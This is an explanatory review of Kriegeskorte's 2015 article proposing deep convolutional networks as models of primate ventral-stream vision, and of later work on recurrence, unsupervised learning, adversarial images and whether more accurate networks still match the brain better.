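# Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's 2015 review of deep neural networks as models of biological vision

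## What the 2015 article argued and the evidence behind it

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's *Deep Neural Networks*, a review published in the Annual Review of Vision Science in November 2015, proposed that vision scientists adopt deep neural networks, computer models that pass an image through many layers of simple units. Engineers had built these networks to label photographs, without particularly trying to imitate the brain. Kriegeskorte considered them the best starting point then available for a working theory of biological vision, and proposed making them more brain-like from there.

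### The complaint

Kriegeskorte began with the shortcomings of his own field, computational neuroscience. Researchers built models that a computer could run and neurons could plausibly implement, then tested them against recordings. But most of these models were shallow and performed simple computations. None could recognise the object in an ordinary photograph, so none could account for the brain areas that recognise objects.

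Some cognitive scientists had turned their theories of complex thought into running programs, but with only behavioural data they struggled to choose between programs that fitted equally well. Others built neural networks in the 1980s, but these handled only toy problems. Brain imaging later supplied the missing neural measurements. By Kriegeskorte's account, researchers were then so busy analysing scans that they fell back on box-and-arrow theories, with the boxes now mapped on to brain regions.

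Kriegeskorte argued that recognising a cat in any pose and any light takes a great deal of knowledge about what cats look like, and that this knowledge may not compress into a short formula. The early, general algorithms of artificial intelligence had failed on real tasks, and the field progressed when systems began to learn large amounts of detail from examples. He thought that computational neuroscience would have to make the same change, even if the resulting models were too complicated for anyone to grasp intuitively.

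### How the networks work

A unit in such a network is a very rough sketch of a neuron. It takes a set of input numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant b:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The unit then passes z through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear function, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers could compute only what a single linear layer can. A nonlinear network with even one intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function from inputs to outputs, given enough units. Deeper networks often need far fewer units to approximate the same function, because later layers can reuse the results of earlier ones.

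The weights come from training. The programmer starts with random weights, shows the network an image and measures the error between its output and the correct label. The backpropagation algorithm works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much a small change in each weight would reduce the error. Training then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats over many images.

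Networks for vision also use convolution. A unit in an early layer receives input from only a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same small feature detector at every position, because a feature useful in one place is probably useful elsewhere. Between some of these layers, a pooling step keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, so small shifts of the object make little difference. Units in each successive layer draw on larger patches of the image.

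Engineers based this layout loosely on physiology. Primates recognise objects using the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas running from V1 through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Neurons in V1 respond to edges at particular places in the visual field. In IT, the highest stage, the joint activity of many neurons distinguishes objects and categories, with considerable tolerance for changes in position and size.

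*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network that changed opinion. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. The network had about 650,000 units and 60 million parameters, with over 95 percent of the parameters in the fully connected layers. The training set held 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. The researchers enlarged it with shifted and mirrored copies and made 90 passes through it, which took six days on one workstation with two graphics processors. The network won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin.

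Kriegeskorte was interested in how the network represented images internally. Nobody had specified which features it should use, yet the units of its first layer came to detect edges much as V1 neurons do. Some higher units responded to faces or to text, although neither was among the 1,000 categories it was trained to recognize. He cautioned that researchers pick units to display because they are easy to interpret, and those units may be exceptions. A proper comparison with the brain must include whole populations of units and neurons.

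### Comparing a network with a brain

That comparison is difficult because no one knows which unit in the model should correspond to which neuron. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, avoids the need to match them. The researcher shows the same images to the brain and the model, then measures, separately for each, how different the responses to every pair of images are. This produces one table of dissimilarities for the brain and one for the model, and the two tables can be compared directly.

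An invented example with three images shows the procedure.

| Pair | Brain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| cat–car | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| dog–car | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

In this brain, cat and dog evoke similar responses, dog and car evoke quite different ones, and cat and car evoke the most different. The differences between responses are smaller in Model A but rank the three pairs in the same order, whereas in Model B, cat and car are the most similar pair.

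Kendall's tau-a scores the agreement by comparing the three dissimilarities two at a time. It equals the number of comparisons in which brain and model give the same order, minus the number in which they give opposite orders, divided by the total number of comparisons. Model A matches the brain on all three, so its tau-a is 3/3 = 1. Model B matches only in ranking dog–car above cat–dog, so its tau-a is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. A model whose ordering was unrelated to the brain's would score about 0.

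Real scores never come near 1, because brain measurements are noisy and people differ. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach with the available data. To get a lower bound, they compare each person's table with the average of everyone else's. To get an upper bound, they construct the table that agrees best with all the participants at once, which overestimates the ceiling because the table is fitted to those same people. A model that scores between the bounds explains the data as well as anyone can determine from the available measurements.

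### The 2014 studies

The article's main empirical support came from a handful of papers published in the preceding two years. One of them, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (2014), compared 37 model representations with IT cortex. The images were 96 colour photographs of single objects on a grey background, half animate (faces and bodies of people and animals) and half inanimate. The brain data came from functional MRI scans of four people and electrode recordings in two monkeys, which had seen 92 of the images.

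Twenty-seven of the models were older or simpler: edge filters, hand-designed features from computer vision, and HMAX, a model whose builders had taken many of its settings from the neuroscience literature. Each scored below 0.17 against human IT, and pooling their features raised the score only to 0.17. They did not reproduce the way IT grouped human faces with animal faces, which look quite different, and separated animate things from inanimate ones. They mostly grouped human faces with each other, which they could do without representing categories because the photographs were nearly all frontal and looked alike.

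The Krizhevsky network did better, and its scores changed in an orderly way with depth.

| Representation | Tau-a with human IT | Tau-a with early visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Layer 2 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Layer 3 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Layer 4 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Layer 5 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Layer 6 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Layer 8 (category scores) | 0.13 | 0.01 |
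| Fitted combination | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.26–0.48 | 0.13–0.40 |

Layer 7, the last before the category scores, matched human IT best, with a rank correlation of 0.24. Leaving ties aside, this means that the network and the brain ordered about 62 percent of the comparisons the same way, where chance would give 50 percent. The correlation was still below the noise ceiling, whose lower bound was 0.26, so the layer, used without modification, did not explain all the explainable variance in IT.

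The network reached the ceiling only after the researchers recombined its features to match the brain data. They first used 884 other photographs to train three simple classifiers on top of layer 7, for animate against inanimate, face against non-face and body against non-body. They then gave one weight to each of the eight layers and three classifiers, fitted these eleven weights to human IT on 88 of the 96 images, and tested the result on the remaining eight, repeating this until they had tested every image. The combination scored 0.38, well within the ceiling.

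Fitting could not produce a match from just any set of features. The same procedure applied to the older models produced a score of 0.13, slightly worse than their unfitted pool. But the three classifiers added distinctions to the model that researchers already knew to be prominent in IT. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte admitted that this left open why those divisions are strong in IT and others are weaker, such as the one between human and animal faces, which was more marked in layer 7 than in IT. They also warned against reading too much into a full explanation of data from four people and 96 uncluttered pictures. The fitted model scored 0.40 for monkey IT, but they could not estimate a noise ceiling there because they had data from only two monkeys.

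A month later, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) reported a test with harder images in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*. They generated 1,960 pictures by placing 49 computer-rendered objects from seven categories on unrelated backgrounds, with large changes in position, size and viewing angle. They showed each picture to two macaques 47 times, for 100 milliseconds each time, and recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. They then compared the recordings with HMAX, two models of early visual areas and three deep networks. One deep network was a version of the Krizhevsky network that had also been trained on some 15 million images, far more than the usual 1.2 million. Another was a similar network by Zeiler and Fergus.

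They first tested how well a simple classifier could use each set of responses to distinguish the seven categories. For a fair comparison, they took 80 features from each model and 80 recording sites from IT, and added noise to the models to mimic the noise in the recordings. HMAX and the early-vision models did little better than chance. All three deep networks outperformed V4, and the Zeiler and Fergus network matched IT. The networks "rival" IT, as the paper's title puts it, in the limited sense that they held as much readily usable category information as a sample of 80 electrode sites.

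Predicting neural responses was harder. Even the Zeiler and Fergus network failed to explain more than 40 percent of the explainable variance in IT. V4 responses distinguished the categories poorly but predicted IT responses about as well as the deep networks did, so a good score on one test did not guarantee a good score on the other. The RSA results resembled those from the human scans. The Krizhevsky network and the Zeiler and Fergus network came within the noise limit only after Cadieu and colleagues fitted them to IT responses.

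*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) provided the best evidence on why a network trained to label photographs should resemble IT, which neither of the studies above shows very directly. Yamins, Hong and colleagues generated thousands of small convolutional networks and measured how well each one categorised objects and how well a weighted sum of its outputs predicted the responses of 168 IT sites to new images. The correlation between the two measures was 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings, and 0.78 among 2,043 that an automatic search had tuned for categorisation without using any neural data. The best of the tuned networks predicted IT as well as networks that the researchers had selected for predicting IT, but the networks selected for predicting IT did not categorise objects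 as well as the best tuned ones.

The group then built a larger, four-layer network designed for high performance. It predicted 48.5 percent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and its third layer predicted 51.7 percent in V4. Yamins and colleagues also tested a hypothetical observer who knew every object's category, and it predicted IT much less well than the network did, so categories alone do not account for the match. These results came from the networks of 2014, and the link between performance and brain match became more complicated in later years.

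### What Kriegeskorte concluded

The first of Kriegeskorte's four conclusions from these comparisons was that only deep networks recognised objects at levels comparable to people. "Comparable" somewhat overstates the networks' performance on the images of Cadieu and colleagues. People who saw each picture for 100 milliseconds got 85 percent right, while the networks got about 77 percent, even though their classifiers had been trained on labelled examples from the same set. But every other kind of model was much further behind.

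Second, he argued that only deep networks explained how the inferior temporal (IT) cortex arranges objects by similarity. That is true of the models compared, but the deep networks had to be fitted to explain it fully.

His third conclusion was that the networks transform the image gradually, as the ventral stream does, with lower layers resembling earlier brain areas. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's scores support this from layer 2 upwards, but layer 1 showed no reliable resemblance to early visual cortex. One stage of HMAX matched that region better (0.22) than any layer of the deep network did.

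The fourth point was that the resemblance to IT extends beyond a shared division into categories to the arrangement of objects within a category. As evidence, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had compared dissimilarities only among animate objects and only among inanimate ones. Across all the models, those closer to IT on this stricter measure still tended to categorise better, with a correlation of 0.45 for human IT and 0.67 for monkey IT.

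A network with millions of weights can compute an enormous variety of functions, so modellers need a way to narrow these down to the ones a brain might compute. Kriegeskorte argued that in 2015 training on a task did this much more effectively than neural data could, and his programme rests on this claim. The sizes of the data sets make it plausible, since the monkeys in Cadieu and colleagues' study saw 1,960 images, while the Krizhevsky network learned from 1.2 million. He attributed the recent successes in predicting brain responses to new photographs largely to task training. The experiments of Yamins and colleagues support this view, because their search for networks that categorised well found good models of IT without using data from IT.

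Kriegeskorte expected better recording techniques to supply stronger constraints on the models, and new training methods to use those constraints to shape a network's connections and internal responses as well as its performance. He also wanted the networks to be built more like brains. Signals in the Krizhevsky network passed only from input towards output (a feedforward design), whereas signals in the brain also travel sideways and back, so that activity evolves over time. This recurrence was one of several biological features that the networks lacked.

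The article ends with eight "Future Issues", most of them worded as forecasts. In paraphrase they are:

1. Researchers will build networks that carry out demanding real-world tasks and also account for brain activity and behaviour.
2. These models will be more faithful to biology in their architecture, in the nonlinear operations they perform and in the way they learn.
3. Each layer should correspond to an area of the visual hierarchy, both in how it responds and in which images it represents as alike.
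4. Models should predict behaviour in detail, including reaction times to particular images, judgements of similarity, mistakes, and the course of a movement during an interactive task.
5. New forms of supervised training will push networks towards agreement with measurements of brain function, anatomy and behaviour.
6. Recurrent networks will explain how the brain's representation of an image changes from moment to moment.
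7. Recurrent networks will also explain how forward, sideways and backward signals together carry out probabilistic inference on a generative model, that is, how the brain works back from an image to the scene that probably produced it.
8. The field will move beyond naming categories to harder visual functions, among them recognising individuals, shifting attention and gaze, searching a scene, dividing an image into its parts, interpreting its meaning more fully, and guiding movement.

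## Biological features the networks lacked, and whether adding them helped

Kriegeskorte expected the models to become more faithful to biology than they were in 2015. A unit in the Krizhevsky network outputs a single number, which stands for a neuron's firing rate. A real neuron sends out separate electrical pulses, or spikes. It also performs computations within its dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, and different types of neuron have different roles in a circuit. Kriegeskorte acknowledged that the networks left all of this out. They also lacked feedback and learned from labelled photographs, whereas animals mostly learn to see without labels.

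Kriegeskorte still considered the networks biologically plausible because real neurons could perform the units' operations. This claim is weaker than saying that neurons actually perform them, and he conceded that the brain might use different nonlinear functions and learning methods.

### When a difference from the brain counts

Every model simplifies, so Kriegeskorte counted a difference from the brain as an objection only if critics could show that a different kind of model predicts neural responses or behaviour more accurately. A model without spikes, for example, describes the brain in less detail, but the omission would matter only if a spiking model predicted firing rates or behaviour better than the best model without spikes.

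He thought that researchers should challenge these features first:

- the lack of bypass connections, which skip over layers
- the lack of feedback and local recurrent connections
- units that only compute a weighted sum and a fixed nonlinear function
- the rectified linear function
- pooling that keeps only the strongest response
- learning from labelled examples by gradient descent, in a training phase separate from use

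Engineers soon added bypass connections, and by 2020 residual networks, which use them, were among the feedforward models that best matched the brain (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, *Going in circles is the way forward*, 2020). But residual networks are also much deeper than the Krizhevsky network, so the bypass connections may not be the reason for their success.

The rule discourages easy criticism, since nobody knows in advance which biological details matter. But it also requires critics to build a working rival model, which may be impossible for reasons unrelated to the brain. Kriegeskorte acknowledged that recurrent vision models had not yet reached human performance on real-world tasks. Under the rule, the absence of feedback therefore could not yet count against feedforward networks, although nobody doubted that the brain has feedback.

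The outcome also depends on what researchers measure. A standard feedforward network gives one fixed response to each image, but a test against brain responses averaged over time will not reveal this limitation. Kriegeskorte's rule also gives no basis for choosing between two models that predict equally well, even if only one is small enough to fit inside a skull. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues later argued that good predictions are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The rule is therefore a reasonable way to decide which missing features to work on, but a poor reason to dismiss the others.

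### Recurrence

Kriegeskorte thought that feedforward networks could model the first sweep of signals through the visual system, which takes about 100 milliseconds to reach IT. He doubted that they could explain what happens next. Monkey neurons distinguish individual faces more clearly after that first sweep, and strong divisions between categories appear in human recordings only after about 200 milliseconds.

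A recurrent network may seem to be a wholly different kind of machine, but any recurrent network that runs for a limited time has a feedforward equivalent. Suppose that a layer of 1,000 units receives an image x through weights W, and its own previous activity through weights R. With f as the nonlinear function, its activity over three time steps is:

h₁ = f(Wx)

h₂ = f(Wx + Rh₁)

h₃ = f(Wx + Rh₂)

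A programmer can "unroll" this network by laying out the three steps as three successive layers. Signals then travel only forwards, and the output is identical. The unrolled version has 3,000 units and two copies of R, each of which may contain a million connections. Ten time steps would take 10,000 units and nine copies. The recurrent network needs only its original 1,000 units and one copy of R because it reuses them at each step.

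Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argued that needing fewer connections would matter to a brain, which has to grow, power and train each one. Having fewer weights to learn might also allow a network to learn from fewer examples, and later work did find that recurrence helps most when training data are scarce. A recurrent network can also spend more time on difficult images. In one experiment that van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe, a recurrent network stopped once its confidence in an answer reached a threshold. By changing the threshold, the researchers could make this one network roughly match the accuracy of three different feedforward networks, using the same average amount of computation as each. Not every task allows this saving, because it requires an operation that is worth repeating.

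Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, tested whether recurrent networks explain the brain's activity over time. They recorded from 15 people viewing 92 images, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity millisecond by millisecond. They made an RSA table of dissimilarities for each moment at each of three stages of the ventral stream. The division between animate and inanimate things peaked at about 160 milliseconds in the highest stage and about 260 milliseconds in the middle stage, the reverse of the order that a purely forward sweep would produce.

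They then trained networks to reproduce these changing tables, using 141,000 other pictures of the same kinds of object, and tested the networks on the original 92 images. For a fair comparison, they used larger filters in the feedforward networks to give them about as many weights as the recurrent ones, and let the feedforward units build up activity gradually. The table shows how well each type of network followed the rise and fall in the average difference between responses.

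| Stage of the ventral stream | Feedforward, correlation with brain | Recurrent, correlation with brain |
|---|---|---|
| Early (V1–V3) | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| High (including IT) | 0.47 | 0.97 |

These correlations describe only one average curve per stage, which is much easier to match than the full pattern of differences. The recurrent networks also did better on the full patterns. But because the training targets came from the MEG data, the experiment shows only that a recurrent network can reproduce the brain's dynamics when trained to do so, not that learning to recognise objects would produce them.

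*Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System* (2018) provided some evidence that adding recurrence helps. Recurrent networks trained only to label ImageNet photographs predicted how responses in macaque V4 and IT changed over time. Networks whose units merely responded at different speeds predicted these changes less well, so differences in response speed alone are unlikely to explain the result.

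Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, looked for images on which the brain might need recurrence. They tested monkeys, people and the Krizhevsky network on 1,320 images, then chose 266 "challenge" images that the monkeys recognised much better than the network did and 149 "control" images on which monkeys and network performed about equally. They recorded from 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys and measured when a simple classifier using those signals could identify the object as accurately as the monkeys did. The median time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images.

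Neurons in IT began responding to both sets of images at almost exactly the same time, so the delay was not caused by signals from the challenge images reaching IT later. The delay also remained when Kar and colleagues equalised simple properties of the images, and when the monkeys viewed the images without doing a task. The Krizhevsky network predicted 44 percent of the explainable variance in IT at around 100 milliseconds, but less than 20 percent between 150 and 200 milliseconds, when many of the challenge images became identifiable.

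Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better than networks with eight, and so did a shallow recurrent network called CORnet. The Krizhevsky network may therefore have failed because it performed too few steps, rather than because it was feedforward. A recurrent network can be unrolled into a feedforward one with more layers, which implies that extra layers can supply those steps as well as loops can. The case for loops then depends on anatomy and economy, because the brain has a great many loops and they let it perform more steps with only a few visual areas.

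More recent experiments give strong evidence that the human brain uses recurrence. Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, showed people 24 images, each followed by a distracting pattern after either 17 or 600 milliseconds. A pattern shown after 17 milliseconds disrupts recurrent processing but should leave the first forward sweep intact. Using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, they found that this early pattern changed how the brain represented the objects from about 100 milliseconds onwards. They did not test whether a recurrent model would predict these changes.

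Tests of recurrent models have had mixed results. In *Visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* (2022), a recurrent network trained on the meanings of scene descriptions matched early visual cortex better than a feedforward version. But *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with EEG recordings, including a version of CORnet whose "IT" layer predicted the recordings about as poorly as the deepest layers of the other convolutional networks.

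The clearest negative result comes from *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025), which compared the behaviour of 15 networks with that of over 200 people on images made difficult by hiding parts of the object, adding clutter or scrambling the picture. Researchers had linked each of these manipulations to recurrent processing. Larger networks, whether or not they were recurrent, performed better, and the manipulations they found hardest were closer to those people found hardest. Among the recurrent networks, however, the larger ones matched people's confusions between categories less closely.

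Kriegeskorte's sixth forecast, that recurrent networks would explain how the brain's representations change over time, has come partly true. Recurrent networks follow the time course of brain activity better than feedforward networks of similar size, but nobody has shown that they generally predict people's mistakes better. Researchers are still working out what the sideways connections do. Farzmahdi, Adeli and colleagues, including Kriegeskorte, trained recurrent networks to recognise faces or objects (*Lateral recurrence dynamically refines visual representations for task performance*, 2026). The networks separated individual identities more clearly over successive time steps, and this improvement disappeared when the researchers shut off the sideways connections. Further recordings are needed to find out whether those connections do the same job in the brain.

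### Working back from image to scene

The networks of 2015 were discriminative: they went straight from an image to an answer. A generative model instead describes how scenes produce images, and a visual system that has one can ask which scene would best account for what it sees. By Bayes' rule,

P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

As a made-up example, suppose a bear-shaped image could come from a small toy nearby, which would produce it with probability 0.6, or a large animal far away, which would produce it with probability 0.3. In a house, where nine in ten bears are toys, the products are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for the toy and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for the animal, so the bear is a toy with a probability of about 95 percent. In a forest, where only one in ten is a toy, the products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the bear is real with a probability of about 82 percent. The appeal is that the observer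 only has to update its expectations about bears, because objects produce images the same way in both places.

To infer what is in a real scene, the brain cannot try every possible combination of objects, surfaces and lights, because there are too many. The "deep mystery of vision", Kriegeskorte wrote, is how the brain combines this kind of inference with fast discriminative recognition. He suggested that a forward sweep might produce a quick guess, which recurrent processing would then correct. In one version, higher areas predict the activity of lower areas, and the prediction errors drive the corrections. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* (2018) described ventral-stream responses as consistent with such error signals.

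Kriegeskorte returned to the question in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024), with twelve co-authors drawn in roughly equal numbers from supporters of the generative and discriminative views. They found that most of the evidence fit both views. People can extract a lot of meaning from images shown for 50 milliseconds or less, which seems to leave little time for testing hypotheses. But experimenters have mostly used clear images, for which prior expectations make little difference, so a generative system could answer quickly too. Neurons in V1 respond to the hidden edges of partly covered objects, as expected if the brain infers whole objects. But a recurrent network trained only to classify might also learn to fill in edges because that helps it classify.

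Peters and colleagues could not name any component that would identify a system as discriminative or generative. They left open whether a recurrent discriminative network differs in any testable way from a system that performs repeated inference on a generative model. They also did not know how neural activity represents probabilities, and they noted that researchers needed to build concrete hybrid models before comparing them with purely discriminative and purely generative ones.

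They proposed testing all three types on the same tasks, using images from a graphics program. The experimenter would then know what each scene contained and could introduce unfamiliar kinds of scenes, which generative models should handle better. Kriegeskorte's seventh forecast, that recurrent networks would explain how the brain performs probabilistic inference on a generative model, was therefore still unfulfilled in 2024, and the field had not even agreed on what would count as evidence that the brain does this.

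### Learning without labels

Kriegeskorte wrote that modelling how the brain learns, and not just the finished system, would require unsupervised learning, which uses images without labels, and reinforcement learning, which uses rewards. His example of an unsupervised network was the autoencoder, which is trained to compress an image in a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it, and must learn regularities in the images to do so. But the evidence at the time, including his own 2014 study with Khaligh-Razavi, favoured training with labels.

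Later unsupervised methods worked better. In contrastive learning, the programmer makes two altered versions of each photograph, for instance by cropping it in different ways. The network learns to respond similarly to versions of the same photograph and differently to different photographs. Zhuang and colleagues reported in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream* (2021) that networks trained this way predicted neural responses in several areas of the ventral stream at least as well as supervised networks did.

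Baghel and colleagues made a similar comparison with human EEG. They used recordings from ten people viewing 16,540 images to learn a mapping from each network's features to the EEG, then tested it on the same people's responses to another 200 images. Two of the networks had the same architecture, but one had learned from ImageNet labels and the other by a contrastive method. Their predictions correlated almost equally well with the recordings, at 0.670 and 0.673 respectively.

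The unsupervised network only matched the supervised one at predicting brain responses, so it does not count as a challenge under Kriegeskorte's rule. The tie is still progress, because modellers can now drop the unrealistic assumption of supervised learning without losing accuracy. It also brings the second forecast, of greater biological fidelity, closer to being met. Both networks still learned by backpropagation, so these results do not show how a brain would adjust its connections.

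### Images designed to fool

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a particular network misclassify it. The usual method is backpropagation with a different target: the programmer leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. One explanation for why this works so well is that each unit computes a weighted sum. If every input changes by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the total rises by

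ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Many changes too small to see can add up to a large one. The Krizhevsky network's input image has about 150,000 colour values. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.01, the sum rises by 15.

People usually notice nothing odd about adversarial images, and critics took this as evidence that the networks see differently from us. Kriegeskorte was less sure, because designing such an image requires complete knowledge of the network's connections, which nobody has for a human brain. He suggested that each person might have adversarial images of their own that would not fool anyone else, and argued that any system that learns from limited examples must have some such weaknesses. He also noted that an image designed for one network often fools another, especially if both learned from the same photographs.

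That last observation let researchers test people without knowing their neural connections, by designing the images on networks and then checking whether they affected people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed et al., 2018) found that the alterations influenced the choices of people who saw the images only briefly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran et al., 2023) found that very slight alterations biased people's judgements even when they had time to look. So people are susceptible, as Kriegeskorte suspected, but many people share at least some of these weaknesses with each other and with networks.

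Gaziv and colleagues obtained much stronger effects in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023). Small image alterations designed using ordinary networks hardly affected which object people reported seeing. Alterations of the same size designed using networks trained to resist adversarial examples often changed people's answers, and could push them towards a category the researchers had chosen. This result counts against the ordinary way of training networks. It meets Kriegeskorte's standard for a valid challenge because a different kind of model predicted human behaviour better.

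## Whether better object recognition still yields better brain models

Kriegeskorte argued for borrowing networks from engineers partly because, in the studies he reviewed, models that recognised objects better also tended to resemble IT more closely. He did not treat this as a law, since engineered systems such as planes and trains work well without copying animals. He wrote that "within the architectures explored so far, at least," training for performance seemed to lead to representations like those in IT. That qualification mattered because the relationship changed once networks became much more accurate than the Krizhevsky network, whose top prediction was correct for only about 60 percent of ImageNet photographs.

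### Decline or plateau

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, tracked the correlation across a decade of newer networks. They began with Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks vision models by how well they predict primate neural and behavioural data. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted monkey IT responses better, up to about 70 percent accuracy, where the best explained roughly half of the neural variance. Networks more accurate than that predicted the responses less well. The peak is barely above the 48.5 percent that Yamins and colleagues reported in 2014, although the two scoring procedures may not be strictly comparable.

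The trend describes the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, not the average network. Brain-Score also accepts pseudonymous submissions, so nobody can be sure how some of its networks learned. Linsley and colleagues therefore tested several hundred networks from a public software library against a second set of IT recordings. The monkeys had looked at different points in natural photographs, which let researchers map how strongly the neurons responded to each part of an image. The correlation reversed again. 111 networks matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. EVA-02, a superhuman network from 2023, matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

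A third comparison examined which features people and networks use to recognise objects. In an online game called ClickMe, players highlight the parts of a photograph that identify the object. Linsley and Serre (2023) reported in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* that players tend to choose the faces of animals and the wheels and headlights of cars. To make an equivalent map for a network, the researchers calculate how much a small change to each pixel would alter its decision. The network that best matched the human maps had been trained to resist adversarial examples, and it captured about half of their variance. More accurate networks matched the human maps less well. One recognised a hare partly from the surrounding grass, whereas people concentrated on its head.

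Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, ran a more controlled test. Networks downloaded from the internet differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affects the brain match. Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 networks themselves, varying the architecture, the size and the number of training images. They used ImageNet and EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories chosen to reflect the objects that matter to people. They then scored the networks against recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and against the mistakes that primates made on 240 test images. Two formulas summarise how the scores grew with training:

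Neural score: S = 0.48 − 0.55C^(−0.16)

Behavioural score: S = 1 − 1.4C^(−0.06)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, divided by 10¹³. In each formula, the first number is the limit that the score approaches and the second term is the remaining gap. To halve the neural gap, C must be multiplied by k, where k^0.16 = 2, so k = 2^(1/0.16), or about 76. Halving the behavioural gap takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times the compute. The table applies the formulas to a network trained with 10¹⁹ operations.

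| Training compute | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ operations | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 76 times as much | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 times as much | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The neural score is already close to its limit, which is less than half of the maximum possible score. The behavioural score can in principle reach 1, but it would still be far below that with 100,000 times the compute. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the formulas may not hold beyond the scales they tested, so the prediction of a perfect behavioural match is much less certain than the neural plateau.

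More training data improved the brain match more than larger networks did. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the best use of ten times the compute is to show the network about five times as many images and only double its size. Scale improved the match to behaviour most, followed by IT, V4, V2 and V1.

Architecture mattered mainly when training images were scarce. With few images, the recurrent network CORnet matched the brain better than convolutional networks and transformers, a newer design that lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly. With more images, the other networks matched the brain about as well as CORnet. Adding recurrence alone is therefore unlikely to end the plateau.

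### Why the studies disagree

The two studies differed in the networks they tested and in what they measured. Many of the networks in Linsley and colleagues' sample were first trained on huge collections of web images, sometimes with captions, while Gokce and Schrimpf trained theirs mainly on two curated image sets. Linsley and colleagues plotted the match to IT against recognition accuracy, whereas Gokce and Schrimpf plotted a score covering four brain areas against compute. Gokce and Schrimpf's formula can only rise and level off, so a slight decline at the highest levels of compute would look like a plateau.

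The behavioural findings are easier to reconcile. Gokce and Schrimpf compared which objects networks and primates confuse, whereas the ClickMe maps show which parts of an image influence the answer, so a network could make increasingly human-like mistakes while relying more on the background. The studies agree that making today's networks better at recognition no longer reliably makes them better models of IT, which is the point that matters most for Kriegeskorte's programme.

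In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) found further evidence of a decline. For each pair of categories, they found the combination of responses that best separated the two, then used it to measure how strongly the responses to each image favored one category over the other. They did this for monkeys and networks and correlated the results. Two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other, but 43 networks averaged only 0.29 with the monkeys. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match monkey V4 and IT less closely (a correlation of −0.70).

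But Qian and colleagues used the layer just before the category scores in every network, and that layer may become less brain-like as networks grow. Du, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment*, tried to identify which image a person was viewing by matching EEG or MEG recordings to a network's features. Larger networks did not reliably improve identification with features from the final layer, but did with features from intermediate layers. The choice of layer cannot explain Linsley and colleagues' results on IT, because they used the best-matching layer of each network.

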